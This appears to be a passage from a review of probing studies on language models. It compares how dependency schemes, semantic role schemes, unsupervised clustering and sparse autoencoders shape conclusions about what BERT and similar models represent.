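### Ruling out easier explanations

The gap between UD and SUD changed little when Kulmizev and colleagues trained every probe on the same number of sentences. The full treebanks ranged from 3,664 sentences for Turkish to 48,814 for Russian, and the probes did well in Russian and poorly in Chinese, which has one of the smaller treebanks. Because the amount of training data might have explained the results, they cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences and trained the probes again. Accuracy fell slightly in some layers for the largest treebanks.

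Kulmizev and colleagues also tested whether SUD trees are harder to learn, which could have explained the probe results. They trained full parsers, programs that produce trees, on both versions of the treebanks. These parsers started from BERT, and training could adjust its weights. Their average UAS was 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD. When the label on each link also had to be correct, the averages were 86.5% for UD and 86.8% for SUD. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers take this as evidence that learnability doesn't explain the probe results.

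This shows that a powerful learner can handle both schemes, but not that they are equally easy for a structural probe. Unlike the probe, the parser can change BERT's activations, and it scores each possible pair of head and dependent directly instead of turning the tree into distances and depths. If tall trees are hard to express as distances and depths, that would lower only the probe's accuracy. A fairer check would keep BERT's weights fixed and score pairs directly under both schemes, for example with the probes that Hewitt and Liang trained to find each word's head.

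Other experiments with parsers make it even less likely that UD trees are generally easier. In *Comparing Learnability of Two Dependency Schemes*, Tuora, Przepiórkowski and Leczkowski (2021) trained five parsers on 21 treebanks in 18 languages, mostly Indo-European, once with UD trees and once with SUD trees. Of the 58 statistically significant differences, 46 favoured SUD and 12 UD. The differences were usually small, with SUD's average advantage in UAS ranging from 0.03 to 0.61 points across parsers.

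SUD's lead came mainly from three graph-based parsers, which score the possible links between words and search for the best complete tree. They produced 36 of the significant results for SUD and four of those for UD. The other two parsers, which build a tree step by step, produced 10 for SUD and 8 for UD. Kulmizev and colleagues also assembled their trees by scoring all possible links, so this step is unlikely to explain UD's advantage in their study.

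*A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (Wisniewski and Lacroix, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2017) conflicts with this less than its overall result suggests. Wisniewski and Lacroix took UD treebanks in 38 languages, changed one construction at a time, and trained a step-by-step parser on the results. UD did better in 129 of 222 comparisons (58.1%). But its clearest win was for coordination, where the alternative made words like "and" the head, which SUD doesn't do. For phrases such as "is nice", the alternative made "is" the head, as SUD does, and UD did better in only a quarter of the languages.

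Wisniewski and Lacroix also tested whether simple measures of a treebank could predict which version would parse better. Picking the version with shorter links was right only 43.6% of the time, which is below chance. The best measure, how well a head's part of speech predicts its dependent's, was right 64.8% of the time. So it is hard to predict which of two reasonable schemes a given learner will learn more easily, and a gap of a few points in a probe's score is not strong evidence about a model.

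Kulmizev and colleagues found higher accuracy under UD than under SUD for almost every part of speech, with the largest gaps for function words. Prepositions are usually easy to attach in UD, which links "on" to the noun after it. SUD links it to whatever the whole phrase modifies, which is often ambiguous. In "she saw the man with the telescope", "with" could belong to "saw" or to "man". The same ambiguity arises in UD when attaching "telescope", so UD's advantage on prepositions should be offset by a disadvantage on nouns, but accuracy on nouns was also higher under UD.

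### Tree height

The increase in tree height from UD to SUD was the best predictor of UD's advantage. Across the 13 languages, the average height is 4.20 in UD and 5.91 in SUD. Kulmizev and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between each language's increase in height and UD's lead in that language, so differences in height account for about two-thirds of the variation in UD's lead. Differences in the average length of links did not correlate significantly with it. The table gives figures for eight languages. Adpositions are prepositions and their equivalents that follow the noun.

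| Language | Average height, UD / SUD | Adpositions, share of words | Scheme that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.40 / 8.18 | 25% | UD |
| Hindi | 4.25 / 7.41 | 22% | UD |
| Chinese | 4.30 / 6.56 | 5% | UD |
| Italian | 4.21 / 6.28 | 14% | UD |
| Finnish | 3.42 / 4.22 | 2% | No clear difference |
| Basque | 3.49 / 4.18 | 2% | SUD |
| Turkish | 3.01 / 3.37 | 3% | No clear difference |
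| Korean | 3.86 / 4.07 | 2% | No clear difference |

Finnish, Basque and Turkish use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate function words. The Finnish "huoneesta" ("from the room") is a single word, so there is no preposition for SUD to place between the verb and the noun. The word attaches directly to the verb in both schemes, and the tree stays the same height.

The Korean treebank often leaves function words joined to the content words beside them, which removes most of the difference between UD and SUD. If the annotators had split the words more finely, the SUD trees would probably have been taller, and the result might have been different even with the same BERT model.

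The effects of height and function words are hard to separate, because treating function words as heads makes SUD trees taller. Chinese has few adpositions but a large difference in height, and it clearly fits UD better, which is weak evidence that height matters beyond the number of adpositions. Arabic is a partial exception. Its trees gain 2.62 levels in SUD, more than Italian's 2.07, yet Kulmizev and colleagues don't list it among the five languages with a strong preference for UD. With only 13 languages, a few cases like this can strongly affect the overall pattern.

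### A preference of the model or a fit with the probe?

There is a case that the preference for UD is real, because the activations, sentences and type of probe were the same for both schemes, and other learners did about as well with SUD as with UD, or better. Something about BERT's activations, or about this way of reading them, must therefore favour UD.

The results also changed from layer to layer while the trees stayed the same, so tree height alone can't explain why UD's average advantage appeared only at BERT's third layer, or why the Basque and Turkish results tended to favor SUD mainly in the early and late layers. It is also plausible that BERT would put content words close together, because it learns by filling in missing words, and "sat" is probably more helpful than "on" for guessing that the missing word is "chairs".

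However, if "sat" and "chairs" are close because their meanings go together, UD's advantage may have little to do with grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used nonsense sentences to show that structural probes rely partly on meaning, and UD is the scheme that links meaningful words directly. Running both schemes on nonsense sentences would show how much of UD's advantage depends on meaning.

The evidence better supports a fit between tree shape and the probe. Height is a property of the annotation, since a linguist can change it by converting the tree without learning anything new about the sentence. The probe's errors are also consistent with this explanation. The SUD probe was slightly better than the UD probe at finding the root and the words directly attached to it, but its accuracy dropped faster further down the tree. Both were equally accurate on sentences of up to ten words, and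 SUD fell behind as sentences got longer.

More recently, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness using only UD labels. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, they trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The deeper a head was in the UD tree, the less often the probe found its links. At a depth of 10, the probe did about as well as raw distances between activations, which need no training. SUD trees put more words at large depths, so we should expect a structural probe to do worse on them even if the model encodes both schemes equally well.

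Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as words get further apart in the sentence. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points. This should have favored SUD, whose links are slightly shorter on average (3.00 words against 3.14 for UD in the 13 treebanks). UD still scored higher, which suggests that the effect of height, or a real tendency in BERT's activations, was large enough to outweigh the difference in link length.

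Tree shape probably explains most of UD's advantage, though not necessarily all of it. The evidence firmly establishes only that, in most of these languages, a linear map recovers UD distances and depths from BERT's middle layers more accurately than SUD ones. This doesn't show that BERT uses direct links between content words when it predicts text, because both sets of labels could be derived from features that correspond to neither scheme. Comparing rival labels that don't form trees, such as labels for who did what to whom, avoids the problem of tree height.

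A year later, two members of the original team, Kulmizev and Nivre, revisited the result and asked whether a high UAS means that a model encodes those particular trees, or whether other plausible trees would do as well. They called the 2020 study a "cautionary tale" and attributed its results to a combination of tree shape, the choice of probe, the way treebanks split words, and differences in word structure between languages. Other things being equal, they preferred methods that don't assume a particular scheme, but they didn't want to give up on trees, since some questions can't be studied without them.

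### What newer models add

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between UD and SUD on current models. Newer probing studies usually use only one scheme. Diego-Simón and colleagues used UD, and so did Chen and Chin (2026) in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. Chen and Chin probed 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found distinctions that UD's distances leave out.

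*AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of treebanks for African languages, does use SUD with recent language models, but through prompts rather than probes. It explains some of SUD's rules in the prompt and has the model write out a tree. A good answer would show that the model can apply SUD on request, but not how it arranges its activations when nobody has asked for a tree.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used an older scheme, Stanford Dependencies, with five models, the largest of which was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Hewitt and Manning had used the same scheme when they introduced the structural probe. Stanford Dependencies treats prepositions as heads of their nouns, as SUD does, but makes auxiliaries depend on the main verb, as UD does. So the probe's original success was with a scheme that combines features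 of the two that Kulmizev and colleagues later compared.

Vigneaux and colleagues scored each kind of link separately and found large differences. The probe on BERT was very good at linking passive auxiliaries to their verbs but poor at linking the main verbs of two clauses, such as "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Three measures explained about 74% of the variation in scores across 42 kinds of link: the typical distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that serve as heads. Each additional bit of variety, measured so that similar words count as partly the same, went with a score about 8 percentage points lower.

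Average scores for whole schemes are hard to interpret because changing the scheme changes the mix of links, and with it how far apart the linked words are and how varied the heads are. An average can therefore move by several points for reasons that have little to do with which scheme better fits the model's representations. A better comparison would first match links on distance, depth and variety of heads.

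A comparison on newer models might also come out differently, because most large language models, including Mistral and Llama, process text only from left to right, whereas BERT and ELMo use the words on both sides of each word. When a left-to-right model processes "on" in "She sat on chairs", it hasn't processed "chairs" yet. The activation for "on" can reflect SUD's link to "sat", but not the identity of the noun that UD makes its head.

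Probes on these models also do poorly on prepositional phrases, where UD and SUD differ most visibly. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", their probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", which produced a wrong tree. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large, which reads in both directions. The possible causes they suggest include training data in which most linked words are neighbours, a structure in the activations that no linear map can capture, and mistakes by the models themselves.

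## The same sentences under three schemes for who did what to whom

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In both "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John", John is the agent, Mary is the recipient and the book is the theme, the thing that changes hands. The roles stay the same even though the subject changes from John to Mary. A probe can predict each role separately, so tree height doesn't cause the problem it did with UD and SUD.

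### One sentence, three sets of labels

Linguists disagree about how many roles there are and how specific they should be. PropBank numbers the main participants of each verb from Arg0 to Arg5. Arg0 is the participant most like an agent, Arg1 is the one most like a thing acted on, and the meaning of the higher numbers depends on the verb. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, defined the same way for every verb. It sorts verbs into classes by the grammatical patterns they allow, and each class uses some of these roles. FrameNet groups verbs by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and each frame has its own roles.

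*The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design* (Kuznetsov, 2021) compares the schemes on the sentence "Mary bought a car". This table adds two sentences that differ from it only in the verb.

| Sentence | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary bought a car | Mary: Arg0, car: Arg1 | Mary: Agent, car: Theme | Mary: Buyer, car: Goods |
| Mary sold a car | Mary: Arg0, car: Arg1 | Mary: Agent, car: Theme | Mary: Seller, car: Goods |
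| Mary saw a car | Mary: Arg0, car: Arg1 | Mary: Experiencer, car: Stimulus | Mary: Perceiver, car: Phenomenon |

A probe could get every PropBank label right for these sentences by labeling the subject Arg0 and the object Arg1. It would also need information about the verb to choose between FrameNet's Buyer and Seller. VerbNet is in between, because its roles are the same for buying and selling but different for seeing.

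### Learning which layers to read

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, trained probes on all three kinds of label for the same text. Their English data had 11,300 newspaper sentences with 23,900 labelled participants. The labels started as PropBank annotations, and a project called SemLink supplied the VerbNet and FrameNet equivalents. Kuznetsov and Gurevych kept only the verbs whose roles all had unambiguous equivalents. This made the comparison clean, but it probably removed some of the verbs on which the schemes differ most. Their German data, Heidelberg University's *SR3de*, was much smaller, with 2,800 sentences and 5,500 participants.

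They probed multilingual BERT. The probe receives the activations for a verb and one participant, and a single linear layer predicts the role. Instead of reading one layer of BERT, the probe learns how much to use each of them. The input for a word is

e = γ Σ s_l h_l, where s_l = exp(a_l) / Σ exp(a_k).

Here h_l is the word's activation at layer l, and the sums run over all the layers. Training adjusts one number a_l for each layer and an overall scale γ. The second formula, called softmax, turns the numbers a_l into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if layers 0, 1 and 2 have a_l values of 0, 1 and 2, their weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The weighted average of the layer numbers is 0 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.67 = 1.58, which researchers call the centre of gravity. Kuznetsov and Gurevych gave the verb and the participant separate sets of weights, so a probe could read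 them from different layers.

A centre of gravity of 5 could mean that a probe reads only layer 5, or that it reads layers 2 and 8 equally. Kuznetsov and Gurevych therefore also compared the complete sets of weights with those of simpler "anchor" tasks, such as identifying a word, its part of speech or its grammatical relation to its head. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for weights p and q is

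D(p, q) = Σ p_l log(p_l / q_l).

The divergence is zero when the weights are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a role probe has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three layers. Its divergence is 0.03 from an anchor task with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 1.17 from one with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The role probe weights BERT's layers much as the first anchor task does, which is a clue to the kind of information it needs.

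### Similar accuracy, different layers

The untrained model in this table is a copy of BERT with random weights. Accuracy is the best score on held-out development data.

| | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English:** number of labels | 5 | 23 | 189 |
| Accuracy, trained / untrained BERT | 96% / 67% | 94% / 47% | 92% / 18% |
| Centre of gravity, verb | 5.47 | 4.28 | 4.36 |
| Centre of gravity, participant | 6.11 | 6.05 | 6.16 |
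| **German:** number of labels | 10 | 29 | 300 |
| Accuracy, trained / untrained BERT | 71% / 49% | 73% / 30% | 59% / 10% |
| Centre of gravity, verb | 5.18 | 5.24 | 5.13 |
| Centre of gravity, participant | 6.12 | 6.06 | 5.75 |

In English, accuracy under the three schemes is within four points, but the probes read the verb from different layers. With PropBank labels, the layer weights for the verb resemble those for grammatical relations, whose centres of gravity are 5.36 for the head and 5.57 for the dependent. With VerbNet and FrameNet labels, the weights move to lower layers and resemble those for identifying the word itself or its dictionary form. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference and might conclude that BERT encodes "semantic roles" and that the choice of scheme hardly matters.

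This fits the way the schemes define their roles. VerbNet and FrameNet both assign roles according to groups of verbs, so predicting a role requires information about the verb's group, which the probe isn't given. Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that BERT's lower layers contain information about verb meaning. The VerbNet probe also puts some weight on higher layers associated with syntax, which makes sense because VerbNet groups verbs partly by their grammar.

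In English, the layers for the participant barely change between schemes. Knowing whether "Mary" is the subject or the object helps under all of them, and the weights for participants mostly resemble those for grammatical relations. Older role-labelling programs similarly determined the verb's meaning first and then labelled the participants.

### Why German PropBank looks like FrameNet

In German, the PropBank probe draws on much the same layers for the verb as the other two probes do. Its centre of gravity is 5.18, close to those for identifying a word (5.20) and its dictionary form (5.09), and far from the 6.01 for grammatical heads. The other tasks show no comparable reversal between English and German, only a general tendency for German probes to draw on higher layers. This suggests that the PropBank result doesn't come from a difference between the languages, such as German's freer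 word order.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych explain that the German labels are PropBank labels mostly in name. They come from SALSA, a corpus of newspaper text that German researchers had annotated with FrameNet-style frames. The organisers of a 2009 competition in role labelling wanted similar data for all their languages, so they converted these annotations semi-automatically into PropBank's format (Zhang and Pado, 2009, *German corpus for the CoNLL-2009 shared task*). They turned agent-like roles into Arg0 and theme-like roles into Arg1, then assigned the remaining roles higher numbers based on frequency and grammatical patterns.

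The numbered labels still reflect the frames they were converted from. In SALSA, the German verbs for "welcome", "criticise" and "regret" can all belong to a frame for expressing a judgement, and the conversion labelled the thing judged Arg3. So in "the speaker welcomed the decision", the decision is Arg3, but in "he defended the proposal", where the verb belongs to another frame, the proposal is Arg1. Both are direct objects, and English PropBank would normally label both Arg1. A probe therefore needs some information about the verb's frame to predict the German labels.

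Konca, Lücking and Mehler (2024), in *German SRL*, criticise the same labels for reasons unrelated to probing. PropBank's numbers stop at 5, but the German ones go up to 9. Konca and colleagues consider Arg0 and Arg1 clear but call the status of the others "unclear at best". By their counts, the numbers from 6 to 9 make up less than 1% of the labels in the full German corpus, so they can't have had much effect on a probe. But all the labels above Arg1 together make up about a fifth, which could easily affect which layers the probe learns to read.

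I find this explanation convincing, though Kuznetsov and Gurevych offer it only as an assumption. A direct test would label the same German sentences with English-style PropBank roles and check whether the probe again draws on the syntactic layers. Konca and colleagues have since built a German corpus by translating English sentences and transferring their PropBank labels, but its sentences are different, so comparing the two corpora would change both the text and the labeling scheme.

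A researcher who knew only that the English and German labels were both called "PropBank" might have concluded that multilingual BERT processes German verbs differently from English ones. Kuznetsov and Gurevych recommend that probing studies state which scheme and version they used, and report results for several schemes where possible. The history of the labels matters because converting them from one scheme to another can preserve distinctions that the new scheme's definitions don't mention.

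### Could label counts or data explain it?

The schemes differ in number of labels as well as in content, but the number explains little by itself about which layers a probe needs. In English, FrameNet has 189 labels, eight times as many as VerbNet, and their centres of gravity for the verb differ by only 0.08. German PropBank has ten labels and behaves like the 300-label FrameNet. The number could still matter between five and 23 labels. Merging VerbNet's roles into five broad ones and retraining the probe would test this.

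More labels also mean fewer examples of each. The English data averages about 4,800 participants per PropBank label and about 130 per FrameNet label. In his dissertation, Kuznetsov tested the effect of data quantity by training English probes on 100 to 5,000 sentences. The rough pattern of layers appeared after 500 to 1,000 sentences, and with less data the weights were more even. Having less data probably explains some of the evenness in the German weights. It doesn't explain the English result, because more even weights would move the centre of gravity towards the middle of the model, and FrameNet's is well below the middle.

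Small differences between centres of gravity still deserve caution because Kuznetsov and Gurevych give one value for each task, with no range from repeated training runs. German PropBank's value is only 0.29 below the English one, so the comparison with anchor tasks is stronger evidence than that difference alone.

Layer weights are also an indirect guide to where BERT stores information. If two layers contain the same information, the probe can use either, and a layer whose activations have larger entries contributes more at the same weight. When Kuznetsov trained a probe to judge which of two sentences was longer, it relied on layers 8 to 10, although the task needs only counting. A probe for the length of one sentence relied on middle layers. The format of a task can evidently change which layers a probe relies on, so reliance on a high layer does not prove sophisticated processing. The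 three role schemes do at least share a format.

The most serious limitation is that the shift in layers shows only what information each set of labels requires and where a linear probe finds it most easily. It isn't evidence that BERT has a category like Buyer, which the probe could derive from the verb's identity and the participant's grammatical position. If a researcher made a control task by sorting verbs into random groups and shuffling PropBank's numbers differently for each group, a probe would have to identify the verb to predict the labels, so it would probably read the lexical layers too.

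Some of Kuznetsov and Gurevych's other results make such a derivation plausible. They also probed an alternative to role categories, in which people rate each participant on 11 properties, such as whether it acted on purpose. The probe's predictions accounted for 83% of the variation in ratings of whether a participant is sentient, 78% for awareness and 75% for acting on purpose, but only 22% for being created and 11% for being destroyed. A probe could combine the well-predicted properties into something close to "Agent" even if BERT had no such role. These properties still come from people, unlike the groupings in studies that induce roles without role labels.

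### Changing the images instead of the labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same method to explain the same model with two different concept datasets. The model sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "corn field". The datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, are collections of images in which people had labelled objects.

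In one of their methods, essentially a concept probe, they trained a logistic regression on the model's activations for each of 32 concepts, once with each collection. They then compared the two weight vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The probes worked fairly well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the average similarity was below 0.1. For "rock", the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.83 and the similarity was −0.02. When features are correlated, different weights can rank images in much the same way, so testing each probe on the other collection would better show whether the probes disagree.

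Another method names individual units of the network after the concept that activates them most. Of 123 units, about half received very different names depending on whether ADE20k or Pascal supplied the labels (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so units that respond to several concepts would explain only a few of the differences.

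Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the collections' contents are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room. The collections also use different labels, so a unit labeled "plant" with one can be labeled "potted plant" with the other. Because the images, the frequency of each concept and the available labels changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

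If the sentences stay the same and only the scheme changes, any systematic difference in the results must come from the labels or from how well the probe can fit them. But this comparison is poor at catching confounders, because every scheme shares the same text. For example, if a "bed" probe has actually learned to detect sleeping animals, testing it on new images will reveal the problem more reliably than relabeling the old ones.

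Kuznetsov also varied the text while keeping the scheme fixed. He trained probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations on four English treebanks, all annotated in UD, with text ranging from product reviews to novels and legal documents. The layer weights hardly changed, except that they were more even for the smaller treebanks. This suggests that the scheme affects layer weights more than the text does, though he didn't repeat the test with semantic roles. The result is also compatible with the kind of difference that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, because two probes can use the same layers but different directions within them.

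## Groupings found without giving the probe the categories

A probe trained on PropBank roles or UD labels can't reveal a grouping outside those categories. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) instead gave a probe only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a phrase names an entity, and then examined how it had sorted the phrases. Other researchers use no labels and group activations by similarity. Finding a familiar category in these ways is better evidence about the model than a high score from a probe trained on that category.

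### Thirty-two unnamed classes

Named entities are the people, places, organisations, dates and similar things that a text mentions. Annotators had sorted the entities in the English data into types such as "person" and "date". Michael and colleagues trained the probe without these types and added a roughly equal number of noun phrases that weren't entities.

Their method, latent subclass learning, makes the probe answer through 32 hidden classes. For each phrase, the probe receives x, a list of numbers computed from a language model's activations, and gives each class i a score W_i · x. The probability that the phrase is an entity is

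p = σ(log S) = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ exp(W_i · x)

and the sum covers all the classes. One high score is enough to make S large, so the probe can recognise people with one class and dates with another. Suppose there are only three classes, with scores of 2, 0 and −1. Then S = 7.39 + 1 + 0.37 = 8.76, and p is about 0.90. The first class supplies 84% of S, so the phrase belongs mainly to that class. After training, the researchers assign each entity to its highest-scoring class and compare the groups with the human types.

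The probe could answer every question correctly with a single class, so training includes two extra terms that encourage useful groups. Let q(x) be the 32 shares of S for phrase x. Their entropy, H(q) = −Σ q_i log q_i, is 0 when one class has everything and log 32, about 3.47, when all classes have equal shares. The two terms are

spread term = log 32 − H(average of q(x) over a batch of phrases),

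commitment term = average of H(q(x)) over the batch.

The spread term is small when the probe uses all 32 classes about equally often, and the commitment term is small when the probe assigns each phrase clearly to one class. Training minimises the usual penalty for wrong answers plus 1.5 times each term.

Michael and colleagues tested the terms on BERT-large. They measured agreement with the human types by precision and recall. For each entity, precision is the share of its group that has the same human type, and recall is the share of that type that falls in its group. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P and R are the averages of precision and recall over all entities. In the table, the effective number of classes gives less weight to classes that the probe rarely uses. The last column shows how many classes the probe divides a typical phrase among.

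| Training | F1 | Effective number of classes | Classes per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 0.41 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Spread term only | 0.27 | 4.8 | 31.2 |
| Commitment term only | 0.23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both terms | 0.48 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Full supervision with human types | 0.87 | 8.6 | 1.9 |

The probe divided each phrase among nearly all the classes when it used only the spread term, and put every entity in the same class when it used only the commitment term. The human types had some influence on the method, because the researchers used agreement with them to choose the two terms' weights.

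### People, dates and small numbers

In the main experiment, ELMo and BERT-large both had an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.87 for full supervision and 0.23 for putting all entities in one class. BERT's word vectors, taken before the model has used any context, scored 0.26.

The averages hide large differences between types. ELMo's groups matched "person" with an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for BERT, which tended to group people with countries and nationalities. BERT's groups matched "date" at 0.70, compared with ELMo's 0.38. Events, laws and languages all scored 0.03 or less for both models. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack a clear "person" group because it splits rare words, including many names, into pieces.

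Both models also produced a grouping that the annotators hadn't used. The annotators' types separate cardinal numbers such as "three" from ordinals such as "third". The probe grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger numbers separate. A supervised probe might well have learned to tell cardinals from ordinals, and nobody would have noticed the other division.

For semantic roles, the groups were finer than PropBank's. The effective number of roles in the data was 8.7, but the probe used about 19 classes with BERT-large and 22 with ELMo. With BERT-large, a typical Arg0 was in a group that was 52% Arg0 but contained only 17% of all Arg0s. It makes sense that the main roles would split, since Arg0 covers both the buyer in a purchase and the seller in a sale.

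However, the spread term rewards the probe for using many classes, so a high class count alone is weak evidence. In another task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the probe used about 16 classes with BERT-large, although the human scheme has only one kind of "yes". For semantic roles, the same training produced only about three classes from BERT's word vectors, so the contextual activations must contain some finer distinctions. These distinctions may concern the verb or the position of a phrase more than its role.

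For grammar, the probe received pairs of words and predicted whether UD links them. BERT-large's groups agreed little with UD's labels, with an F1 of 0.19 against 0.84 for full supervision. BERT's groups tended to combine subjects with objects, and to combine determiners, adjectives and prepositions, all of which usually come before the noun that UD attaches them to. The links still came from UD, so comparing UD with SUD would require repeating the experiment with SUD's links.

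Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. If "person" appears when the probe wasn't given that category, the distinction is probably prominent in the activations, but the model may still represent a category that doesn't appear, such as "law", in a way that this probe missed. Full supervision does much better overall, so the activations clearly contain more information about the human types than the groups show.

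### A thousand clusters

The yes-or-no task steers the probe towards distinctions that help with that task. Michael and colleagues consider this an advantage because plain clustering tends to pick up only the strongest patterns, such as which word an activation belongs to. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), by contrast, argue in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* that any supervised task influences which categories a researcher finds, so they clustered BERT's activations without one.

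Dalvi and colleagues began with 250,000 sentences of news text and kept about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. The clustering algorithm starts with each activation as its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the total spread within clusters, measured by squared distance. They stopped the algorithm at 1,000 clusters.

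The results include clusters that few linguists would have thought to look for. BERT's activations for decimal numbers formed one cluster for percentages and another for sums of money. Land, sea and air animals formed separate clusters. One cluster combined words for female relatives with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny", even where the sentence gave no information about gender.

Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a human scheme when at least 90% of its words had the same label. In BERT's last layer, 30% of the clusters matched one of 44 part-of-speech tags, and 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation. Other linguistic schemes each matched fewer than 10% of the clusters, including semantic tags (9.6%), phrase types (6.3%) and the noun and verb categories of the dictionary database WordNet (3.9%). When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broader ones, matches rose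 to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser parts of speech than the standard tags.

The numbers support only a weaker conclusion. Merging tags can only increase the number of matches, because a cluster that is 90% singular nouns is also at least 90% nouns. The test also doesn't check how much of a tag a cluster covers. A cluster of German place names counts as a match for "proper noun", although it contains only a small fraction of all proper nouns. The 30% is therefore the share of clusters that fall almost entirely within one tag. It doesn't show that BERT has a group of activations corresponding to the whole tag. Testing that would require measuring recall.

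### How training can add the labeler's categories

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), a later study by an overlapping team, reports much higher figures. Part-of-speech tags matched 87% of last-layer clusters in BERT, 83% in RoBERTa and 86% in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. But the team had first fine-tuned all three models to predict those tags. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, changes a model's weights and therefore its activations.

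In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) had already directly compared clusters of BERT's activations before and after fine-tuning, with the same number of clusters and the same rule for a match. They also fine-tuned BERT for a different task, judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative.

| Study | BERT's fine-tuning | Clusters | Required share of words | Clusters matching a part-of-speech tag |
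|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | None | 1,000 | 90% | 30% |
| Durrani and colleagues | None | 600 | 95% | At most 23% |
| Durrani and colleagues | Part-of-speech tags | 600 | 95% | Up to about 84% |
| Durrani and colleagues | Positive or negative reviews | 600 | 95% | Under 5% in the final layers |
| Yu and colleagues | Part-of-speech tags | 600 | 90% | 87% |

Fine-tuning on the tags raised the share from at most 23% to about 84%, so it accounts for most of the gap between the 2022 and 2024 figures. Fine-tuning on reviews instead replaced most part-of-speech clusters in the higher layers with clusters of words from positive or from negative sentences, while the lower layers changed less.

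The new groupings also affect what the models do. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, found the cluster most relevant to each prediction, and subtracted the cluster's average activation from the activation the model uses to classify the review. This changed 44% of the predictions, compared with 0.14% when they subtracted random vectors of the same size. The result shows that the groups are more than a by-product of the clustering algorithm, though a large effect is unsurprising so close to the output.

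A labeler's taxonomy can therefore become the model's own if the model trains on the labels. What a probe's success means depends on whether developers had already trained the model on similar categories. For example, a chat model trained to refuse requests under a written policy might well have a category close to that policy's definition of harm. These experiments mostly used small models and narrow tasks, so they don't test this.

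### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each activation in exactly one group, although a word can be a noun, a food and the subject of a verb at once. A sparse autoencoder allows for this by describing each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, without labels. For an activation x, it computes

f = g(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

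Here f lists how strongly each dictionary item is active, and g sets most of these values to zero. The second step uses the active items to rebuild the activation as x̂. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, and either penalises the use of many items or allows only a fixed number to be active. Researchers call the items latents or features, and name each one by looking at the text that activates it.

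In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's true features, as some researchers had hoped. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

As the dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. In earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three features in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. If "vegetable" split in the same way into root vegetables, leafy vegetables and others, whether the model seemed to have a vegetable category would depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

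Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones miss. They trained autoencoders of eight sizes on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature carried new information if adding it made the rebuilt activations more accurate, and duplicated something the smaller dictionary already had if it made them less accurate. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

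Larger dictionaries have a different problem, because they can combine simple features into complex ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and would describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and need only one to describe the same square. The sparsity requirement favours the second description even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

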